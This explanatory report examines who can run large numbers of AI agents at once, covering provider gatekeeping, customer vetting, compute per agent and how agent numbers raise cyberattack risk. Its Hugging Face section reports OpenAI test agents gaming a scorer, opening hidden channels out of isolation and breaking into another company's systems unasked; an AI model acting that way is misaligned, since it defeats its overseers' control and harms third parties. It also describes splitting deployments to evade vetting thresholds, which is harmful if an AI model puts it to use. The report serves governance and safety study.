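# Who can run large numbers of frontier AI agents at once: compute reservation and customer vetting

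## What a large agent deployment is and how one is obtained

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, uses tools, and works on a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A programmer might use one agent to fix a software bug, while a company might run ten thousand at once, each fixing a different bug. Running that many takes a capable model and a great deal of computing power, and few actors have both. Only a small number of companies build frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Most other actors have to buy or rent the model, the computing power, or both, and the seller may ask who they are, limit how much they get, or turn them away.

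### Agents, tokens and chips

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty agent products, uses four criteria rather than choosing among existing definitions. A product must be able to do most of a task without constant user input and break a broad goal into parts, which in practice means reliably making at least three tool calls on its own. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation, which requires permission to write to a computer, and handle instructions that leave much unsaid. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots by their ability to act on the world rather than only interact with the user, and from ordinary software by their ability to adapt to vague instructions. A looser definition, a model in a loop with tools,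 also includes systems that do one narrow job. The difference hardly matters for the question of computing power.

The model inside the agent is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between the units are called weights, or parameters, and the developer sets them during training. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 600-word page is about 800 tokens.

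A model's context is all the text it processes to produce the next token, which consists of its instructions, the task, and the record of what has happened so far. The model retains only what the surrounding software puts back into the context from one call to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding".

When an agent repairs a fault, the scaffolding places the fault report in the context, and the model writes a few tokens that name a file to open. The scaffolding opens the file and adds its text to the context. The model reads the longer context and writes a correction, then the scaffolding runs the program's tests and adds the results. This continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. A single task can involve hundreds of such rounds, each of which requires inference.

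An agent is easy to copy because its instructions and history are only a few files, and one set of weights, loaded once onto a group of chips, can serve many agents. Running the copies is expensive because the chips must do the computation for every token and hold working data for each agent's context in memory while the model writes. A plan to run a hundred thousand agents therefore has to focus on hardware.

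However, the number of agents does not by itself determine how many chips they need. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory, and they point out that one piece of hardware can process requests from several instances in a single batch. An agent also needs no computation while it waits for a web page to load. "A million agents" could therefore mean a million that are all writing at full speed, or a million stored histories of which a few thousand are active at any moment, which would need far less hardware.

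To add up chips of different makes and ages, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The measure leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for inference, so two stocks of chips with the same total in H100-equivalents may not support the same number of agents.

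### What counts as one deployment

A concurrent deployment is a set of agents running at the same time under the direction of one person or organisation, however many accounts or machines they are spread across. The definition counts by who directs the agents because counting by the agents themselves quickly causes problems.

The difficulty of counting agents is clearest in work on legal liability. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a hypothetical household that lets its AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends a group of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. An agent somewhere in this chain routes the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. When investigators call three months later, the cheap agents no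 longer exist. The assistant and its copies count as eighteen agents if each is counted separately, but as one if copies with a common goal are counted together, and perhaps that one agent also includes the other company's model.

Arbel and colleagues do not think any simple rule settles this. A copy may share only the original's weights, or also its instructions, or its entire history. An agent may gradually receive new weights and memories until nothing of the first version remains. Instances may last for minutes or years. An outsider cannot read an agent's goals from its weights and has to infer them from behaviour, but two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

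They answer by separating two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each act of an AI system to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the unit that did the harm. They argue that the law will need both, because the people who use agents cannot foresee or watch every decision. They propose a new kind of company to supply both, run by AI systems and owned by humans whose names are on record. That proposal concerns who should answer for harm. Thin identification is nearly sufficient for establishing who can assemble a large deployment, because a company that sells tokens or rents out chips can check its customer without deciding how many agents the customer's programs amount to.

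Counted this way, the household's eighteen copies belong to one deployment, along with any other agents the household starts. An actor who opens two hundred accounts across three companies and runs fifty agents on each also has one deployment, of ten thousand agents. A firm that sells a ready-made agent to a million subscribers may buy all its tokens through a single account, but the subscribers set the tasks. As long as the firm leaves the direction to them, these are a million small deployments, though the company that sells the firm its tokens may see only one very large customer.

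A deployment may also have no human principal. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) raises the possibility of a model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing power to copy itself. Egan and Heim want providers to confirm that whoever obtains the computing power is a legitimate legal entity, which would address this case without anyone having to count the copies.

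One can also count computation instead of individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers this approach for AI systems in general, because a tally of basic operations avoids the question of how to count a system that can move between machines or split in two. But someone must then interpret the number of operations and estimate how heavily the chips are used. A useful description of a deployment therefore gives both the number of agents and the tokens per second they produce.

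### Three routes and their gatekeepers

The simplest way to run many agents is to buy tokens from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells the use of a model it hosts. The customer's software sends text to the provider over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's reply the same way, so the customer needs no special hardware. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that an agent that works through an API can run from a consumer laptop, whereas an agent that runs its own copy of the weights needs computing power on site. Ten thousand agents would need more than a laptop to manage their files and tools, but the heavy computation would still happen in someone else's data centre.

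The model provider can observe the agents more closely than any other gatekeeper. Every request and reply passes through its systems, so it can inspect them, usually with an automatic filter, unless it has promised the customer otherwise. It can also refuse individual requests, cap an account's use or close the account. It cannot see what the agents' tools do on the customer's own machines, beyond what the scaffolding reports back into the context, or what the customer is buying from a rival provider.

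An actor who does not want to go through a model provider can rent chips from a cloud provider and run software of their choice on them. The actor must then supply a model, usually an open-weight one, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters and sells access. This distinction matters for control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can alter an open-weight model and run it without oversight, and that its developer cannot take the release back.

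*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers can learn about their customers and how they can restrict them. A provider can use billing records and basic data on how its chips are running to measure how much computation a customer uses and, for large jobs, probably to tell training from inference. It can also verify customers' identities with enough effort. Without direct access to a customer's code or data, it cannot tell which model is running or what instructions the agents have. It can shut out a customer altogether, but Heim and colleagues judged that it could not yet block one particular model while leaving the rest of the customer's work alone.

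The last route is to own the chips. The chip seller, and any government that requires a licence for the sale, can control access only at the point of sale. The seller knows its direct buyer, the quantity and the delivery address, but very little about what happens to the chips afterwards. Egan and Heim's main argument for supervising the cloud is that a seller cannot recall an exported chip or control its use, whereas a cloud provider can cut off rented access at any time.

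| Route | What the actor must bring | Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying tokens | Money and an account | Model provider | Account details, text in and out, tokens used | One request, extra volume, or the whole account |
| Renting chips | Money, model weights, technical staff | Cloud provider | Identity, billing, chip use, probable type of work | The rental as a whole, but not one particular model |
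| Owning chips | Capital, model weights, staff, a site with power | Chip seller | Buyer, quantity and destination at the time of sale | The sale, and little after it |

In practice the routes overlap. Large cloud companies often sell hosted models as well as chip rental, so one company may know a great deal about customers who use its hosted models and much less about those who rent its chips. The companies that control access also depend on one another. Heim and colleagues note that Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google for computing power, and OpenAI on Microsoft. The cloud companies in turn need chips. A developer that runs its own model on its own chips needs no outside approval once it has the chips. Heim and colleagues argue that rules for cloud providers should also cover this case, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal.

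### Customer vetting

The power to refuse customers is of little use to a company that does not know who they are. Customer vetting means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The practice comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer, or KYC, and is meant to keep criminals and terrorists from moving money.

Egan and Heim describe the American version, which rests mainly on the Bank Secrecy Act and its amendments. A bank must establish the customer's identity and look for the beneficial owners, the people who control a company or own a large part of it (at least 25 per cent, in the US definition they cite). Without this step, a criminal could hide behind a shell company, which does no business of its own. The bank then assesses the customer's risk and examines riskier customers more closely. It keeps monitoring the account and reports suspicious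 activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties.

These measures have not worked automatically. For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and banks largely ignored them, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Efforts to identify who owns companies have also had setbacks. Egan and Heim expected a rule requiring companies registered in the United States to report who controls them from January 2024, but Arbel and colleagues note that the Treasury has since exempted companies created in the country.

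Egan and Heim apply almost every part of the scheme to computing power. A cloud provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and check them against government registers. It would ask in broad terms what the computing power is for, and whether the customer plans to sublet any of it. It would then monitor whether actual use matches the stated purpose, for instance by checking whether a customer who said it would run a model appears to be training one. The provider would report customers who match a high-risk profile, such as firms on a US sanctions list, and keep records of whom it had served or turned away.

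They focused on training new models and left large-scale inference for later work. Their trigger for a full check is the total number of operations a customer uses. That suits a training run, which has an end, better than a deployment of agents, because a small group of agents running for a year could reach the same total as a very large group running for a week.

An actor who wants many agents can stay below such a threshold by splitting them across accounts with different providers, so that each provider sees only a modest customer. Some American bank customers did something similar when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. They split their money across several accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. Agents are easier to divide than a training run because most of them do not need to run in the same building. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information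 to catch this, though they warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another.

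## What many simultaneous agents add to the danger

A person who controls a thousand agents can give each one a different target, set them all on the same target, or divide one large job among them. Any of these may also finish the work sooner. Extra agents help much more in some of these uses than in others, and in some kinds of work they add almost nothing. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where agents can act without hands or equipment and where developers and governments test them closely.

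### More targets at once

Hacking groups normally have to choose their targets, because a sophisticated intrusion can take skilled people months to prepare. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect attacks by AI agents, expect this limit to weaken because agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and tailor the attack to each. Attackers would then be limited more by computing power than by a shortage of experts.

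The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and reported it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers, whom Anthropic believes with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded. Agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group held accounts with Anthropic, so it had passed whatever checks then applied. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

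The work that people still do limits how far such a campaign can grow. If agents take over 80 per cent of the labour on each target, the same staff can cover five times as many targets. This rises to ten times as many at 90 per cent and a hundred times as many at 99 per cent. Someone who wants to attack thousands of organisations therefore gains more from automating the last few per cent of the work than from automating the first 80.

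The 80 to 90 per cent figure calls for some caution because it comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and because a share of "the work" could mean a share of the steps, hours or decisions. A large human team could also attack thirty organisations, so the campaign is better evidence that agents can replace human labour than that they can do more than people could.

Another doubt is that models invent results, so an attacker has to check every claimed success. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this problem is fading. In 2025, AI-written reports of nonexistent faults flooded schemes that pay people for finding bugs. By 2026, the maintainers of Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were receiving more reports of real vulnerabilities than before AI tools existed.

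### Repeated attempts at one target

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When n attempts are independent of one another, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works once in a thousand tries, a single agent trying it will almost certainly fail. With a thousand agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, and with three thousand it is about 95 per cent. When the number of agents multiplied by each agent's chance of success is well below one, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to that product, so doubling the number of agents raises it about as much as doubling each agent's chance of success.

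The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has in effect measured p for a simulated attack. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over its practice network, "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

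If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, two independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success, five have an 83 per cent chance and ten have a 97 per cent chance. A model that usually fails is therefore nearly reliable for anyone who can run it ten times. However, the 30 per cent figure comes from three successes in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's practice networks are also small and undefended, and the tests begin with the attacker already inside.

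The formula will usually give too high a figure for a real target, because the attempts are not independent. They share the target and often the model and instructions. Suppose that one network in a hundred has a weakness the model can find, and that each attempt on such a network succeeds one time in ten. Averaged over all networks, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But every attempt on the other ninety-nine networks fails, so an attacker who picks one network at random has at most a 1 per cent chance of success, however many attempts they make.

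| Attempts on one network | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance if only one network in a hundred has a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The attacker can recover most of the loss by targeting many networks instead of one. If a thousand agents each try a different network, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63 per cent, provided that the networks' weaknesses are unrelated. A large deployment is therefore a greater threat to organisations in general than to any one organisation that has secured its systems well.

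In OpenAI's tests, repeated attempts at some tasks all failed. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, despite many attempts. Some of these tasks may be impossible, in which case more attempts won't help.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents were started at the same time and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work on a program the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

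Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks by agents to vary more than older automated attacks. A computer worm does the same thing on every machine it reaches, so one software patch can stop it everywhere. An agent can adapt at each step, so a patch that stops one agent may not stop another. Agents on different networks will act differently because they have different information, but a hundred copies with the same instructions on the same network are likely to get stuck at the same point. An attacker can reduce this overlap by mixing models, varying the instructions or having the agents record what they have tried.

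Failed attempts may also alert the defender, who can then block the attacker or repair the weakness. In that case the chance that each attempt succeeds, p, falls as the number of attempts, n, rises, and a thousand careless attempts could be less likely to succeed than ten careful ones.

### Division of labour and speed

Running more agents raises the chance of a successful attack much more when the agents share results. Most attacks take several steps, and once one agent has solved a step, the others can start from there. Let s be the chance that an agent solves any one step and k the number of steps. If n agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes the attack is 1 − (1 − s^k)^n. If they share every solution, only one agent has to solve each step, and the chance becomes (1 − (1 − s)^n)^k.

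Suppose an attack has five steps and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving each step. If a hundred agents work alone, the chance that at least one completes the attack is 0.1 per cent. If they share solutions, it is over 99.9 per cent. Real agents will not do this well, because they tend to fail at the same steps and cannot always use each other's solutions. But the gap is so wide that even poor communication could greatly increase their chance of success.

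In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, which it was testing, found a way to share results and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Besides OpenAI's own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

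From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each supposedly cut off from the others and from the internet. Some of them, mostly agents with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

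The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues.

The agents divided up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents with little of their budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. A lone agent could not have benefited from such an experiment, because it stops running once it submits an answer and never learns what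 the scorer did.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get a Hugging Face server to return data it should not have released. Another agent repeated the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on one of the company's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

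Individual agents made the main discoveries, but many agents were searching, and the message board let hundreds use a discovery within hours. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of it may have been a distraction and the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

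The two reports differ in places. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", but although the agents did break in, they did not achieve the purpose of the break-in. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer.

The outside inquiry had limits too. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and it limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Within that period, the inquiry looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards, although related activity had begun in May and continued after the attack.

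Large numbers can make an attack easier to notice, but hundreds of agents can evidently still do a lot of damage before anyone works out what they are. On 4 July, before the attack, agents sent so much traffic through the package store that it stopped working, and the resulting investigation uncovered an earlier break-in. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the next day agents found another way to communicate. Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

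### Where extra agents help less

Adding agents speeds up only the parts of a job that can be done in parallel. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of the work must be done in sequence, n agents can finish the job at most 1/(f + (1 − f)/n) times as fast as one agent. When a tenth of the work is sequential, a hundred agents can finish about nine times as fast as one, and a million can finish no more than ten times as fast.

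Laboratory work often has a large sequential part. Suppose a project needs a hundred days of reading and design, followed by a hundred days of growing cultures and running instruments. A million agents could at best remove the first hundred days. They could propose more experiments, but benches, instruments and trained staff limit how many can run at once. Extra agents also don't help while a plan waits for a delivery or a person's reply to an email.

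Software tasks can have the same problem. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), from Google Research, compared 180 arrangements of agents. Coordination between agents greatly improved performance on tasks that could be split into parallel parts but worsened it on tasks that had to be done in order.

Searching for security flaws is easy to divide among many agents. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a group of 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum, that searched 15 open-source projects for them. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

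Per token, the coordinated group found about three times as many flaws as the separate agents. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. Coordination helped mainly by letting the group choose where to search, and the group found flaws that the separate agents had missed.

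The results were much worse when agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build an online game, with each agent submitting changes to a shared program. Larger groups got a smaller share of their changes into the program, and the share fell steeply for two older models. A group of 80 agents running on one of these, Opus 4.6, proposed 980 changes and left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and every group produced a bad game.

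Agents can interfere with each other even on simple tasks. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. In one run they sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

Groups can also make worse decisions than a single agent. Anthropic divided the facts about a choice, such as whom to hire, among four agents so that the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and those running on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

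These weaknesses may not last, since newer models did better in several of the tests. Developers are also working to fix them. For example, OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities.

Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from using more computation. In *Multi-agent research system*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test of research tasks. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that the group used 3.75 times as many tokens. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. For work of this kind, an actor's supply of tokens may be a better guide to what it can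 do than the number of agents it runs.

### Skill, intent and number

Arguably, the skill of the model matters more than the number of copies. Anthropic's search for security flaws gives this view some support, because the group that found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview found only 41 with Opus 4.8. No model had completed AISI's second practice network, "Cooling Tower", until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Running more copies achieves nothing if a model's chance of success is practically zero.

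Intent to cause harm may be scarcer than capable models or the means to run many copies of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports an argument from people who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of security tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. The same argument applies to running many agents, since many customers could have run several copies of GPT-5.5 at once. If no disaster followed, perhaps few of them wanted to cause one.

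But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what an unrestricted deployment could do. OpenAI filters dangerous security requests in its standard products, but switched those filters off for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It later found that its production software and instructions could make agents over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The attack also shows that large-scale harm doesn't require a person who intends it, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into another company.

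The number of successful attacks also depends on the agents' success rate multiplied by how many agents are running. If a model succeeds three times in ten against some type of network, an actor with ten agents can expect about three successes, and an actor with ten thousand agents and enough such networks can expect about three thousand. In the past, attackers would have had to find and pay thousands of experts to run that many operations. If the model supplies the skill, the number of attacks is limited mainly by how much computing power they can get.

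## How much computing power a given number of agents needs

Agents that run at the same time share the output of the chips beneath them. The number that a machine can carry is its total output divided by what each agent takes:

N = T / (v × s)

T is the machine's throughput, the number of output tokens it produces per second for all its users together. v is the speed at which one agent writes, in tokens per second, and s is the share of its time the agent spends generating rather than waiting for a tool or a person. A machine that produces 35,000 tokens per second can support 1,000 agents that write 35 tokens per second without pause, or 2,000 that write at the same speed but spend half their time waiting.

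T is the hard part to estimate. It depends on the chips, the model and, most of all, how much text each agent has in its context. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, tried to work out how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one model.

The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, from its Blackwell generation. Nvidia links them in racks of 72, and by the end of 2025 it had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. Together these made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The model is Kimi K2.6, which is open-weight and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, it is close to where GPT-5 stood in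 August 2025, so it is capable but not a frontier model.

### How a rack serves many agents at once

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input and stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the KV cache. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time, reading from the cache for each new token.

In both stages the chips have to do arithmetic and also move data between their memory and their processors. They can do the two together, so Epoch AI takes the duration of a stage to be whichever is longer:

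time = max(time for arithmetic, time to move data)

Engineers call a stage compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and bandwidth-bound if the data movement does.

Prefill is compute-bound because the chips load the model's weights once and then use them on thousands of input tokens. A GB200 rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for a request with 8,000 input tokens. Loading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds, but one load serves every request the rack is handling at that moment.

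Decode, the stage when the model generates its answer, is limited by memory bandwidth because the rack must read the weights from memory again for each token. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so each pass takes 0.87 milliseconds and a thousand-token answer takes at least 868 milliseconds. Reading the agent's own cache for every token adds about half a millisecond over the whole answer.

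Providers serve many users together, a practice known as batching, because a single pass through the weights produces the next token for every agent in the batch. That pass takes the same 868 milliseconds for one agent or for hundreds, and each additional agent adds only the half-millisecond for its cache.

Providers can also fill the processors' idle time during decode with prefill work for the next requests, a technique called chunked prefill. The two kinds of work then overlap almost completely. If B is the number of agents in the batch, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack finishes the batch in about

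max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The 1.5 is the arithmetic per agent for both stages, and the other expression is the data movement. With 100 agents, data movement is the limit, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second in total. The two expressions are equal at 869 agents, where the total is about 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that point, the total stops rising and each additional agent slows the others. At about 19,000 agents, each would get 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept.

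Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Correct predictions save passes through the large model's weights. This can triple decode speed, but it doesn't speed up prefill and helps only when data movement limits speed.

These estimates assume that the hardware performs to its specifications. To correct for that, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, on various Nvidia chips. The measurements come from InferenceX, a public collection of tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The predictions fit best when they assumed that the chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimate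 for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

However, the correction for a full rack is an extrapolation, because the largest measured run used much less than a full rack. The uncorrected model overestimated the measured runs by a factor of five on average, but Epoch AI found a smaller bias at high throughput, so the correction for a full rack is smaller.

### Agents per rack

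Epoch AI estimates that all 48,000 racks together could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With the same output length, the total falls to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million at 128,000. An input of 8,000 tokens is typical of a chatbot. An average request from a coding agent has about 25,000, and long coding sessions can pass 128,000.

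The number of agents an average rack can run is the total tokens per second divided by 48,000 racks, then by 35 tokens per second for an agent that never pauses.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, per rack | Agents per rack | Racks for 1,000 agents | Racks for 100,000 agents | Racks for 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 417,000 | 11,900 | 0.08 | 8.4 | 84 |
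| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 3,600 | 0.28 | 28 | 280 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,400 | 300 | 3.4 | 340 | 3,400 |

A million agents with long contexts would therefore need about 3,400 racks, or about 240,000 chips. That is 7 per cent of all the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025. With 25,000 tokens of input, a million agents would need 280 racks. Epoch AI rounded its totals heavily, so only about the first digit of each figure is meaningful.

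Sixteen times as much input cuts the number of agents by a factor of forty. The reason is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Doubling the input doubles both the number of tokens and the number of earlier tokens each must be compared with, so the work of attention roughly quadruples. The cache also grows, so the rack has to move more data for every token it writes.

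### Cached input

The bottom row of the table probably overstates how much computing power real agents need. Epoch AI assumes that every request is new, so the rack processes all 128,000 input tokens each time. But each of an agent's requests mostly repeats the one before. If the provider keeps the cache between requests, the rack only has to process the new tokens.

In practice providers can reuse most of the processing of an agent's input. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) recorded 393 working sessions of Claude Code at SemiAnalysis and replayed them on different chips. In the runs using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. On one set-up with Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 90 per cent of the input was already in the cache.

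Epoch AI's constants also allow a rough estimate of the opposite extreme, in which a rack never processes the same input twice. In its example, the cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or about 4.5 gigabytes for an agent with 128,000 tokens of context. After allowing for the weights and the fixed delay, a GB200 rack running at 30 per cent of its rated bandwidth could read each agent's cache 35 times per second for about 800 agents. Speculative decoding would raise that number, while processing new tool results would lower it. Reusing the cache could therefore more than double the 300 agents in the table.

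Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models and hardware, has also measured directly how many agents a system can run at once. Its test, described in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. Systems may use the shortcuts that commercial providers use, including cache reuse. Requests average about 27,000 tokens of input.

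Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 57.5 agents per chip at 30 tokens per second, or about 4,100 per rack. Epoch AI's figure in the table is 3,600 for a similar input length. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck. Cache reuse and a lower speed should have made Nvidia's figure much higher than Epoch AI's, but DeepSeek V4 Pro should have lowered it because it uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. Nvidia tuned the system, although Artificial Analysis ran and checked the test.

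### Waiting agents and the limits of memory

In the Artificial Analysis test, the median wait for a tool is one second. At 35 tokens per second, an agent needs about 12 seconds to write the 413 tokens of a typical request, so it would be generating about 92 per cent of the time, and the number of agents per rack would hardly change. If the agent instead starts a set of software tests that takes two minutes, it spends only 9 per cent of its time generating. By the formula, the rack could then carry eleven times as many agents, or about 3,300 with long contexts instead of 300.

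At that point memory becomes the limit, because a waiting agent's cache still has to be stored. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The model's weights use half a terabyte, and the rest has room for about 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each. The formula therefore has to cap the number of agents at the free memory divided by the size of one agent's cache, unless the provider stores some caches elsewhere or recomputes them.

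Quilici and colleagues reached this limit in their tests. The B300 set-up could cache 43 million tokens and served 384 sessions at once with few misses. A similar set-up with the older B200 chip could cache 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, it had only 73 per cent of the input in fast memory and fetched nearly 20 per cent more from the host computer's slower memory. Both set-ups had about 112,000 tokens of cache per session.

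Reloading an agent's cache from slower memory is still much faster than recomputing it. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, reloading 32,000 tokens of cache from a host computer took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. An operator who is in no hurry could therefore keep many mostly idle agents, with only a small share of them in fast memory at any time.

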